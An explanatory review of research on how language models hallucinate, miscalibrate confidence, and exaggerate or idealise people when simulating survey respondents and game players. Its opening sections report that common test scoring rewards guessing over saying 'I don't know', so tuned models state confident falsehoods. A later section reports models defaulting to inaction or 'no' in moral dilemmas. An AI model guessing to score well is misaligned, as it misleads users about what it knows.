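Even a calibrated imitator will sometimes state falsehoods. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that this follows from predicting text well, even under ideal conditions. Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person the model has no information about. A calibrated model might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, so any date it gives will almost certainly be wrong.

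A model that is unsure of an answer could say "I don't know", but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests discourage this. If a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, which is better than admitting ignorance. A model tuned to do well on such tests learns to guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average −0.8 points, and guessing would score better than "I don't know" only when the chance of being right was above 50 percent. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main existing tests, because adding a few new tests for false statements would leave the old incentive in place.

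The testing firm Artificial Analysis already subtracts wrong answers from right ones in its test of factual knowledge. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of questions answered wrongly among all those the model didn't get right. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which was also 4 points more accurate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is a revised version of the test without the easiest questions, and the lowest rates on it were 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon.

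The scoring rule changes which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent, but its net score was 46, so it must have answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly, or roughly 70 percent of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and its published figures imply that it got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong.

These rates measure willingness to answer, not calibration. A model could accurately estimate its chances of being right and guess anyway, and a model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero.

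### Repairs

One repair is to have the model state its confidence after each answer, and to reward it for being accurate about that too. Wang and colleagues describe a method called RLCR that uses the reward

z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier score for one answer. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest probability gets the best expected score. If an answer has a 70 percent chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for saying 70 percent, 0.26 for 93 percent and 0.30 for 100 percent. More accurate models still get higher rewards, because a model that honestly reports its chance p of being right gets an average reward of p².

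Ma and colleagues argue that training a model on a combined goal of correct answers and accurate confidence makes the two goals interfere with each other. Confidence tends to be higher on right answers, so training that makes right answers more likely also raises confidence, when an overconfident model's confidence should fall. Their method, DCPO, trains the reasoning only on whether the answer was right, and the stated confidence only on how close it was to a target. That target combines the result of that attempt with the success rate over several attempts at the same problem.

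DCPO lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence from 0.435 to 0.128 while matching the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained both parts together, the ECE was 0.258 and accuracy was 3.5 points lower.

Another obstacle, according to Wang and colleagues, is that reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, so a model that almost never gives a confidence of 30 percent has little chance to learn when it should. Even after RLCR training, their model's accuracy was 39 percent lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 percent lower.

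They therefore add a supervised fine-tuning stage first. The model attempts each training problem 50 times, and the target confidence for each attempt is halfway between the overall success rate and that attempt's result. On a problem the model solves 60 percent of the time, a right answer gets a target of 80 percent and a wrong one 30 percent. The researchers train on equal numbers of examples for each target value, and train the model to imitate the reasoning only in the right answers.

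They compared these methods on Qwen3-8B, using eight sets of mathematics tests like the training problems and eight tests of other kinds:

| Training | Mathematics: right | ECE | Other tests: right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 0.34 | 45% | 0.47 |
| Reward for right answers only | 64% | 0.32 | 44% | 0.52 |
| RLCR | 65% | 0.14 | 44% | 0.31 |
| DCPO | 65% | 0.12 | 44% | 0.32 |
| Extra fine-tuning, then RLCR | 67% | 0.09 | 46% | 0.18 |

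In this comparison, separating the two rewards had no clear advantage over combining them, and neither method reduced accuracy. Ma and colleagues had found that RLCR cut accuracy on one competition test from 40 to 33 percent, but that test has only 30 problems. Wang and colleagues tested many more problems, so a large loss of accuracy seems unlikely. All the fixes worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of questions, where even the best had an ECE of 0.18.

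Developers can also rescale a model's confidence without changing the model. In temperature scaling, they use questions with known answers to find the temperature that makes confidence best match accuracy. For the Llama 3 model, this lowered the ECE from 0.28 to 0.10 on MMLU, but only from 0.46 to 0.25 on TruthfulQA. A single temperature can make a model less confident in all its answers, but it can't lower confidence in popular myths without also lowering it in popular truths.

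*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) used a more flexible rescaling and got the average ECE below 0.05 on most tests, even though raw confidence was often useless for ranking answers. For example, GPT-4o Mini's confidence was 100 percent on 46 percent of MMLU questions, and rescaling has to treat those answers alike unless it uses other information. For Ma and colleagues' model, a small network that predicted correctness from token probabilities barely helped on one mathematics test and made the average ECE across all five tests slightly worse.

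A model's confidence can also change when someone rewords the question. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, suggest asking six paraphrases of a question once each instead of asking the same wording six times. They report that the spread of the answers then better separates right answers from wrong ones.

In the example of 70 and 30 percent, a temperature of 3 reverses the cubing and turns 93 and 7 percent back into the original figures. Real tuning sharpens the answers to some questions more than others, so no single temperature can reverse it for every question. A temperature chosen to match an answer key also won't necessarily restore the share of people who prefer tea. Restoring that share would require data on what people prefer.

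## Why do models exaggerate when they speak as a member of a group?

To study how preferences differ between groups, such as age groups or countries, without running a survey, some researchers and companies have a model answer in a person's place. They describe the person to the model, for example as a 45-year-old man who is a strong Republican. Critics complain that these simulated people vary too little within a group (flattening) and differ too much between groups (exaggeration). A model can do both at once.

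Suppose people's answers to a question have a variance of 100. Of this, 10 comes from differences between the average answers of groups and 90 from differences among members of the same group, so groups explain 10 percent of the variation. Doubling every gap between groups multiplies the first part by four, because variance depends on squared distances:

| | Variance between groups | Variance within groups | Share explained by group |
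|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Gaps doubled | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| Variance within groups halved | 10 | 45 | 18% |
| Both | 40 | 45 | 47% |

With both faults, the total variance is 85, so the standard deviation is still 92 percent of the human one. Someone who checked only the overall average and spread would find little wrong.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured both faults on US political surveys. They gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents and had them answer the same questions. The table shows each result as a multiple of the human figure:

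| Model | Gap between parties | Standard deviation within a party | Share of variance explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, three surveys | 1.4–1.8 | 0.83–0.91 | 2.5–3.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B, three surveys | 1.6–1.8 | 0.56–0.63 | 3.2–4.3 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, one survey | 2.2 | 0.41 | 7.6 |

The figures for GPT-6.1-Sol are roughly what you would get if party explained 10 percent of the variation among real people and 75 percent of the variation among the model's simulated people. The simulated people were also too consistent. Their views on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. GPT-6.1-Sol had the highest correlation, perhaps partly because it answered all the questions in one go.

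### Caricature in free text

Comments and essays have no average or variance, so they need a different test for caricature. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) proposed an early one, which counts a portrayal as a caricature only if it both sets its subject apart and exaggerates.

Suppose the researchers want to know whether GPT-4 caricatures nonbinary people who discuss computers. They have it write 100 comments on computers as a nonbinary person, 100 on computers as "a person", and 100 as a nonbinary person on no set topic. They then train a classifier to tell the first set from the second. If it can't, the comments don't set the nonbinary person apart, so they can't be a caricature.

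If it can, the researchers find the words that best distinguish the second set from the third. The embeddings of these words define a direction that runs from talk about computers to talk typical of the persona. The exaggeration score is

(s − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic)

Here s measures how closely the first set of comments follows that direction, while s_topic and s_persona measure the same for the second and third sets. A score of 0 means the comments read like anyone's comments on computers, and a score of 1 means they read as if the topic didn't matter.

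In a simulated online forum, GPT-4's nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas scored highest for exaggeration. The nonbinary personas wrote about identity and activism even when the topic was computers. Broad topics such as health led to more exaggeration than specific ones, perhaps because a specific question gives the model something to write about besides the persona's group.

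CoMPosT uses no human writing, so it can't show whether real members of a group would also bring up their identity. It can also miss stereotypes. The women GPT-4 simulated scored low, even though one of them, given no topic, wrote about how pleased she was with a new vacuum cleaner.

### The kernel of truth

Many stereotypes start from a real difference. About 10 percent of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2 percent of people worldwide. Red hair is therefore a good clue that someone is Irish, but a bad guess about what an Irish person looks like. In 2016, Bordalo and three other economists proposed that people confuse the two. On their account, people overweight a trait a when it has a high likelihood ratio,

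P(a | group) / P(a | comparison group)

even if most members of the group don't have it.

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, tested this idea on models' beliefs about Democrats and Republicans. For averages, they use the formula

believed average = (1 + γ) · (group's real average) − γ · (other group's real average)

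The belief is accurate when γ = 0. A positive γ pushes it away from the other group, and if both beliefs follow the formula, the gap between them is 1 + 2γ times the real one. If Democrats average 3 and Republicans 5 on a seven-point scale, a γ of 0.5 puts the beliefs at 2 and 6, which doubles the gap.

On questions from the American National Election Studies, the average γ was 0.89 for GPT-4, 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini, and between 0.59 and 0.86 for three open models. People who guessed the parties' positions had an average of 0.44, so they also exaggerated, but less than the models. On a questionnaire about moral values, the models' averages were lower, from −0.33 for a small Llama model to 0.90. In both tests, γ varied a lot between questions.

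Comparing the models' answers with people's guesses is more reliable than comparing them with the real averages. For the election questions, the real averages come from voters who placed themselves on the scale, but the models and the guessers placed "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party". A party's platform may be more extreme than its voters, so some of the measured exaggeration may not be an error.

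### Politics and confidence in banks

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, ran a broader test using 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. For each question, they gave the demographic profiles of about 100 real respondents to four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They asked for the person's answer in one prompt and for the probability of each possible answer in another.

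The researchers also built simple predictors that use no language model. One is a lookup table that finds real people with similar demographics and returns their most common answer. On the US survey, it correctly predicted 58.9 percent of individual answers, the same as the best language model. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, predicted 62.2 percent. On the World Values Survey, the lookup table predicted 38.8 percent correctly and the best language model 27.7 percent.

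The models did much better on the overall split of answers, especially when they stated probabilities, but they greatly exaggerated how much demographics matter. Political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5 percent for people and up to 67 percent for the models.

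These are the most dramatic cases. For the typical question and grouping on the US survey, group explained 3 to 10 percentage points more of the variation in answers in the models than among people. Some of that difference could be noise. In a sample of 100 people, seven political groups would appear to explain about 6 percent of the variation even if everyone answered at random. The human figures come from thousands of respondents, so chance would inflate them much less.

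Asking for a single answer also encourages exaggeration, because the model must predict what a specific person would say. If 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of another say yes, the best guess is "yes" for everyone in the first group and "no" for everyone in the second. Those guesses turn a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap. Stated probabilities are better evidence of exaggeration, because a perfect predictor would have no reason to exaggerate them, and group membership explained too much of the variation in those as well.

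Chen and colleagues present their result as the opposite of flattening, but the share of variance explained by group also rises when members of a group become more alike, as in the example at the start. Because this measure can't separate the two faults, they also compared the gaps between groups directly. With single answers, the typical gap between Sonnet's most and least favourable groups was 2.3 times the real gap on the US survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey.

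Sonnet also picked the wrong group as the most favourable in 50 percent of cases on the first survey and 72 percent on the second. On whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real answers differed by less than 5 points between education levels, while Sonnet's differed by 74. A single γ can't describe errors this uneven, and some of the simulated differences have hardly any basis in real ones.

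More capable models did not exaggerate less. Sonnet exaggerated more than Haiku on both surveys, and with single answers the larger Llama model exaggerated more than the smaller one. In Bang and colleagues' test, GPT-6.1-Sol, the only leading commercial model included, did worst on every measure.

### Does the model need to know more about the person?

A perfect predictor that knew only people's age, sex and party would reproduce both the real gap between groups and the real variety within them, so limited information doesn't by itself explain why models exaggerate. More information about each person might still help.

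Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested this with "digital twins", models that imitate specific people. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to over 500 questions about personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and other matters. They then ran 19 new studies in which 1,784 of these people and their twins answered the same questions, and compared them on 164 outcomes. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, and the correlation shows how well the twins captured which people gave higher or lower answers than others:

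| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Random answers had an accuracy of 0.629. The extra information helped the twins rank people but barely brought their answers closer to the real ones. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the 500 answers, and the psychology-trained Centaur. No version had a correlation above 0.23.

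Part of the problem is that people are hard to predict. An ordinary machine-learning program with the same 500 answers, plus 650 other people's answers to the question it was predicting, stayed below 0.29.

The study identifies five distortions. The twins varied less than people did, with a smaller standard deviation on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They relied too much on demographics. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They were too favourable towards people and technology, and they were too knowledgeable and rational.

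The evidence for the second distortion, which the researchers call stereotyping, is indirect. On average, a full twin's answers differed by 13 percent of the scale from those of a twin given only demographics, and by 25 percent from the real person's. But both twins were the same model with the same tendencies, so their answers would probably have been similar anyway. Neither number compares the differences between simulated groups with the differences between real ones.

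Other changes to the prompt or sampling settings can make the simulated people look more varied without making them more realistic. Bang and colleagues added life stories, told the model that real people hold mixed views, or raised the temperature. With Qwen, this reduced the excessive correlation between answers on different issues, but mostly by making each simulated person answer more randomly. Real people who answered the same questions ten days apart switched sides on 8 percent of them, while the simulated people switched on 15 to 18 percent.

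### Text about a group and text by its members

Another explanation is the training data. People rarely state their race or gender when they write about something else, so when a text names a group, its author may well be an outsider. A model told to write as a member of that group might therefore write the way outsiders imagine its members do.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, a set of studies with 3,200 people and four models from 2023, including GPT-4. They collected answers from members of a group and from outsiders imitating that group, then checked which set the models' answers resembled more. They applied six measures of similarity to each of the four models, which gave 24 tests per question.

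When asked what life is like for members of the group, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of 24 tests for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. On two questions where identity might affect the answer, such as views on immigration, their answers were closer to the outsiders' in 32 of 48 tests for nonbinary people but only 15 for White people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, writing as a person with impaired vision, mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border.

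The effect didn't appear when people judged whether a phrase was offensive, a task where identity made little difference to the answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that it is strongest for groups that outsiders discuss more than members do, such as White people, who seldom mention being White. The models often wrote more like Black men and women when the prompt used a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man", which supports this idea because names usually accompany what people write themselves.

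This is good evidence that models can sound like outsiders, but it doesn't show that the training text is the cause. If text written by outsiders were enough to cause exaggeration, base models should exaggerate too, but the study didn't compare base models with tuned ones.

### Before and after tuning

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three base models with their tuned versions on 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 US survey. The models answered in their own words as members of six groups, such as Democrats, Protestants and people with high incomes, and another model matched each answer to one of the survey's options. The first two columns of results show the average difference between groups as a multiple of the real one. The last two show how much of the probability would have to move to another option to match people's answers:

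| Model | Group differences, base | Tuned | Error, base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.69 | 2.24 | 26% | 46% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.66 | 2.01 | 25% | 37% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.70 | 2.06 | 27% | 43% |

The base models made groups too similar, and the tuned models made them about twice as different as they are. The base models were also better at capturing which groups differ most. But the base models weren't especially accurate. Giving every option an equal share would have produced an error of 27 percent.

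The tuned models' answers within a group were also far too alike. Their wording was 8 to 14 times as similar as the base models', even though the researchers had raised the tuned models' sampling temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety.

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that tuning adds an extra layer of acting. A base model can continue an interview with a Democrat directly, whereas a chatbot is an assistant playing a Democrat. Sharpening, which makes likely answers even more likely, could also explain much of the pattern. In the example with 55 and 45 percent, raising each group's probabilities to the eighth power and rescaling them moves the groups to 83 and 17 percent. The gap grows from 10 points to 67, and the share of variation explained by group rises from 1 to 44 percent, even if the model's original probabilities were accurate for both groups.

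Sharpening has a different effect if both groups lean the same way. If 80 percent of one group and 70 percent of the other favor an answer, sharpening to the eighth power puts both above 99.8 percent, and the gap almost disappears. Sharpening therefore creates large gaps between groups on some questions and nearly removes real ones on others, which could help explain why the tuned models were worse at capturing which groups differ most. It can't fully explain the exaggeration, since Chen and colleagues' models also exaggerated when they stated probabilities instead of choosing an answer.

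The comparison of base and tuned models doesn't cleanly test the theory about outsiders, because the two kinds of model were given different prompts. The prompt for the base models was an interview in which the participant had just said "I am a Democrat", as a member of the group would. The prompt for the tuned models was an instruction to answer as a person with a given attribute, which is closer to how an outsider would describe someone. This difference could account for some of the difference in exaggeration. Giving both versions the same interview would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of tuning. It is also unknown whether the pattern holds for the strongest models, because their developers don't release the base versions.

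### Predictions that matched people

Models predict some group differences correctly. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 imitate 1,271 people who took a 2025 survey of the Baltimore area, using their demographics and their answers to 258 questions. They registered its predictions for 22 questions in the 2026 survey before anyone had answered them, so the model couldn't have memorized the results.

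They then ranked the questions by the difference between two groups, from those where one group scored much higher to those where the other did. A correlation of 1 means that the predicted and real rankings match. Real rankings contain some noise, so the last column shows how well the rankings from two random halves of the human respondents agreed:

| Groups compared | Model and people | Two halves of the people |
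|---|---|---|
| City and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Full-time employed and unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The model predicted differences by place and employment about as well as could be expected. It failed to predict differences by ideology, but conservatives and liberals differed little on these mostly local questions.

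These results are compatible with exaggeration, because doubling every gap between groups would not change the rankings. When Bafna and colleagues ranked the questions by the size of the difference, ignoring its direction, the predictions were significantly better than chance only for city and county residents. For race, the correlation was −0.05. For example, the model predicted that Black residents would keep their windows open for much less time than White residents, but the real difference was small and in the opposite direction. The simulated answers also varied less than people's answers, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10. Simulated respondents may therefore help a researcher guess which group will score higher on a new question, but they predict the size of the difference poorly.

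### Repairs

Jeoung and colleagues warned models that people tend to overestimate distinctive traits, which reduced one measure of exaggeration in most models. In a more elaborate approach, Bang and colleagues gave each simulated person stable traits, randomly assigning a level of interest in politics, a set of values, and particular issues on which the person is more liberal or conservative than their party. They also adjusted the answers to match published totals for each party, which necessarily removes the exaggeration of the gap between parties.

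This method doesn't need any individual's answers to the questions. With Qwen, it reduced the correlation between unrelated issues to 1.1 times the human level on one survey, while the simulated people were almost as consistent over time as real ones. Compared with other methods at the same level of consistency, it reproduced the correlations best for both open models on all three surveys. It was less successful with GPT-6.1-Sol, where ordinary demographic prompts did better once both methods used the party totals.

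Interviews reveal more of a person's quirks. In 2024, Park and colleagues built simulations of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations predicted people's answers to the General Social Survey 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers later. Peng and colleagues point out that the data aren't public, so others can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the survey. Park and colleagues also reported much higher correlations than the digital-twin study, but they calculated the correlations across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure by knowing which answers are popular with everyone, so it is a weaker test of whether the model can tell people apart.

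Fine-tuning on real people's responses can restore variety, sometimes with very few people. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) used an experiment in which 929 people played attackers choosing between two defended targets. Each person estimated the chances that new security measures protected the first target, the second or both. People gave 340 different combinations of estimates, while GPT-4.1, prompted with their demographics, gave only 19. After fine-tuning on responses from about 30 people, it gave between 244 and 374, depending on how the researchers chose those people.

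Besides making the answers more varied, fine-tuning at least halved the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the human one in every ethnic group. The match remained closest for White participants, even when the researchers balanced the training sample by ethnicity. None of the fine-tuned models reliably reproduced the statistical relationships in the original experiment, so a researcher who used them in place of people could still have drawn the wrong conclusions about what influenced the attackers.

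## Do models exaggerate or idealise people in general?

A chatbot can misrepresent people even when nobody asks it to speak as a member of a group. It may idealise them by acting kinder or more logical than most people, or exaggerate them by taking a common human tendency too far.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the request. Suppose people who receive $100 give away $30 of it on average. If someone asks a chatbot what it would do and it gives away $50, it may have the character its developer wanted. But if someone asks it to predict how much people give on average and it answers $50, the prediction is wrong.

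### Are chatbots more cooperative than people?

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, compared ChatGPT with tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries in games that measure traits such as trust, fairness and cooperation. The GPT-4 version was statistically indistinguishable from a randomly chosen person. When its choices differed from the average or most common human choice, they tended to be more generous. It acted as if it were maximizing the average of its own payoff and its partner's.

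That is a close match to a person, but not necessarily to a population. A chatbot that always splits money evenly looks human because many people do the same, but a thousand copies of it would all split evenly, while a thousand people would vary in how much they gave.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) compared GPT-4o with 112 people in three kinds of games. GPT-4o cooperated more than people did in all three. Changing the payoffs significantly changed people's choices but barely changed GPT-4o's.

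Affonso (2026) tested 25 newer models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* and found that they don't all share one tendency. One of the games was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting always earns a player more in a single round, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

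| Player | Share of choices that were cooperative |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% |
| People, in games with one round | about 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% |

The human figure is only a rough guide, because the models played repeated games, where cooperating can bring gains in later rounds. The last of the ten rounds allows a better comparison, because the other player can no longer punish defection. In repeated games, 10 to 20 percent of people typically cooperate in the final round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, while GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Claude therefore looks like an idealised version of a kind person, while the other two look more like the selfish players in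 a game theory textbook.

Some results were close to human ones. In an ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of some money, and both get nothing if the other rejects it. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 percent, compared with an average of 40 percent for people.

Which company developed a model predicted how often it cooperated better than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation did. Developers presumably pre-train on much of the same web text, so this suggests that the differences between them come from post-training. Size matters too, since Anthropic's smaller Haiku models cooperated about 40 percent of the time and its larger recent models about 70 percent. We can't tell from the comparison whether Anthropic wanted this much cooperation or raters happened to reward it.

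### Do models expect too much logic?

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, had five models predict people's choices between gambles in 9,831 problems from a large human dataset. They counted the gamble with the higher expected value, the average amount it would pay over many plays, as the rational choice. A 60 percent chance of $10 has an expected value of $6, so it is the rational choice over a certain $5, though many people would take the $5.

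When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated with this benchmark at 0.94, compared with 0.48 for people's choices. The published errors imply that GPT-4o predicted the higher-value gamble in about 97 percent of problems, while the human choices favoured it in about 74 percent.

Some of this could come from predicting one person at a time, which encourages a model to predict the majority's choice for everyone. But the results were similar, with slightly lower correlations with expected value, when the researchers asked what share of people would choose each gamble. GPT-4o's predictions for monkeys were less rational than its predictions for people, and closer to what people had chosen.

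Step-by-step reasoning caused much of the effect. Without it, GPT-4o's correlation with expected value was only 0.28, and it predicted people's choices less well. For GPT-4-Turbo, reasoning slightly raised the correlation with people's choices, from 0.60 to 0.64, but also raised the average squared error, from 0.137 to 0.160, as you would expect if its predictions were in the right direction but too extreme.

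Liu and colleagues found that people make a similar mistake. In another task, the models saw someone choose one set of sweets over others and judged how strongly the choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking. Earlier research had found that people make these judgements as if others chose almost perfectly rationally. The models may therefore have copied how people think about one another rather than how people actually behave.

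The researchers suggest two explanations for this. Editors remove mistakes from published text, and raters may reward what they expect of a chatbot rather than what a person would do. The researchers didn't test either explanation by comparing base and tuned models.

Several later studies also find that models can be more logical than people or overestimate how logical people are. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models maximize expected gains unless told otherwise. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), reasoning models followed their estimated preferences far more consistently than people did, while conversational models were about as consistent as people. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* reports that models also overestimate how many steps ahead people think in a number-guessing game.

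But models aren't more rational than people in every respect. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that all the models it tested distorted probabilities more than people did, treating likely events as even likelier. The digital twins of specific people were also too rational, so giving a model more information about a person doesn't necessarily fix the problem.

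### Does tuning make predictions of people worse?

The best evidence on tuning and human choices comes from Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*. They compared 120 base models with their tuned versions. Their main test used 10,050 human decisions from bargaining, price negotiations, a game in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer, and two repeated games including the prisoner's dilemma. At each decision, they recorded the probability the model gave to each option and compared it with what the person chose. The table counts the comparisons in which each version's predictions had the higher correlation with people's choices:

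| Human decisions | Base model better | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with many rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Games with one round | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The same reversal appeared within a single game. The tuned model won 61 comparisons and lost 32 in the first round of bargaining, but won 4 and lost 82 from the second round on. When both versions got the same prompt format, base models still won about five times as often in games with many rounds, so prompt format doesn't explain the results.

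Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning teaches a model which behaviour people approve of. In their view, this improves predictions when people behave much as theory recommends, but worsens them when people bluff, retaliate or hold grudges. As evidence, they note that in one-round games, the tuned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. The average correlation was 0.41 for tuned models and 0.28 for base models.

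However, people's own choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium. The tuned models weren't too rational in these games, because they followed the equilibrium less closely than people did. This is partly why moving closer to it helped. For the longer games, the counts show which version predicted people better, but not whether the tuned version overestimated people's kindness. It might instead have been too confident in its initial assessment of a player.

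The lottery result also complicates Liu and colleagues' suggestion about raters. Tuned models predicted choices between gambles better than base models did, at least when they answered without reasoning first. They should have done worse if tuning were the main reason that models predict more logical choices than people make.

The base models kept their advantage even when the models were told to predict what a human would do, winning 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. So the gap isn't only due to tuned models answering for themselves when they should be answering for someone else. All the models had public weights, so the result may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

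### Doing nothing and saying no

People tend to judge harm caused by an action more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested whether chatbots show this bias by comparing GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with three samples of 285 to 491 people.

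Rewording a question can separate a bias towards inaction from a bias towards saying "no". In one dilemma, you hate your job but it helps many people, and the researchers could ask either "Do you quit?" or "Do you stay?" Someone who always prefers inaction answers "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, staying in the job both times. Someone who just likes saying "no" stays when asked the first question but quits when asked the second.

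According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people facing dilemmas about helping others chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. Language models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant doing nothing. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, switching a question between its "yes" and "no" forms shifted people's decisions by 4.6 percentage points and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7.

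The models' omission bias looks like a caricature, since it takes a known human tendency much further. But Cheung and colleagues found no bias towards "no" in people that the models could be exaggerating.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes how researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The chat version had both biases, but the base model and Centaur, a version trained on psychology experiments, had neither. This is fairly strong evidence that the pre-training text is not the direct cause, though it comes from one model family. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the demonstrations a chat model imitates from the effect of its raters' preferences.

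Cheung and colleagues also found that models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, such as when deciding whether to save water in a drought. A developer might well want that, but it is hard to see why one would want moral advice that changes with the wording of the question. Maier blames the practice of tuning chatbots to give answers that people rate highly. A rater who sees the answer to only one wording can't tell that the other wording would have reversed it.

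*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, found large differences between models. It presents each of 218 dilemmas in two versions, in which doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes. In one version of a dilemma about an injured deer, a friend will put the deer down only if you ask; in the other, the friend will do it unless you object. Gemma 3 12B chose inaction in both versions of 55 percent of the dilemmas, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 6 percent. Larger models did so less often in all three families tested. Among Llama models, for example, the rate fell from 49 to 11 percent.

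However, this test can't distinguish omission bias from the bias towards "no", because inaction always means answering "no". It also had no human sample, and the researchers had chosen dilemmas that caused disagreement, where inaction was more common than in the rest. A low rate doesn't guarantee consistency either, since Gemini 2.0 Flash chose to act in both versions of 23 percent of the dilemmas.

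Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, also found exaggeration when models chose whom a self-driving car should save. The models broadly shared people's preferences, such as saving more lives, but tended to be more uncompromising. But Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers, and they reject earlier conclusions from such tests. Cheung and colleagues' results are more convincing because the researchers deliberately varied the wording and gave models and people the same dilemmas.

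### Why simulated experiments find effects that are too large

Some researchers use models to predict the result of an experiment before running it on people, for example whether one message will persuade more people than another. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews two large comparisons of simulated and real experiments (Cui and colleagues, 2025; Hewitt and colleagues, 2024). In both, the simulated effects correlated moderately to highly with the human ones but were too large.

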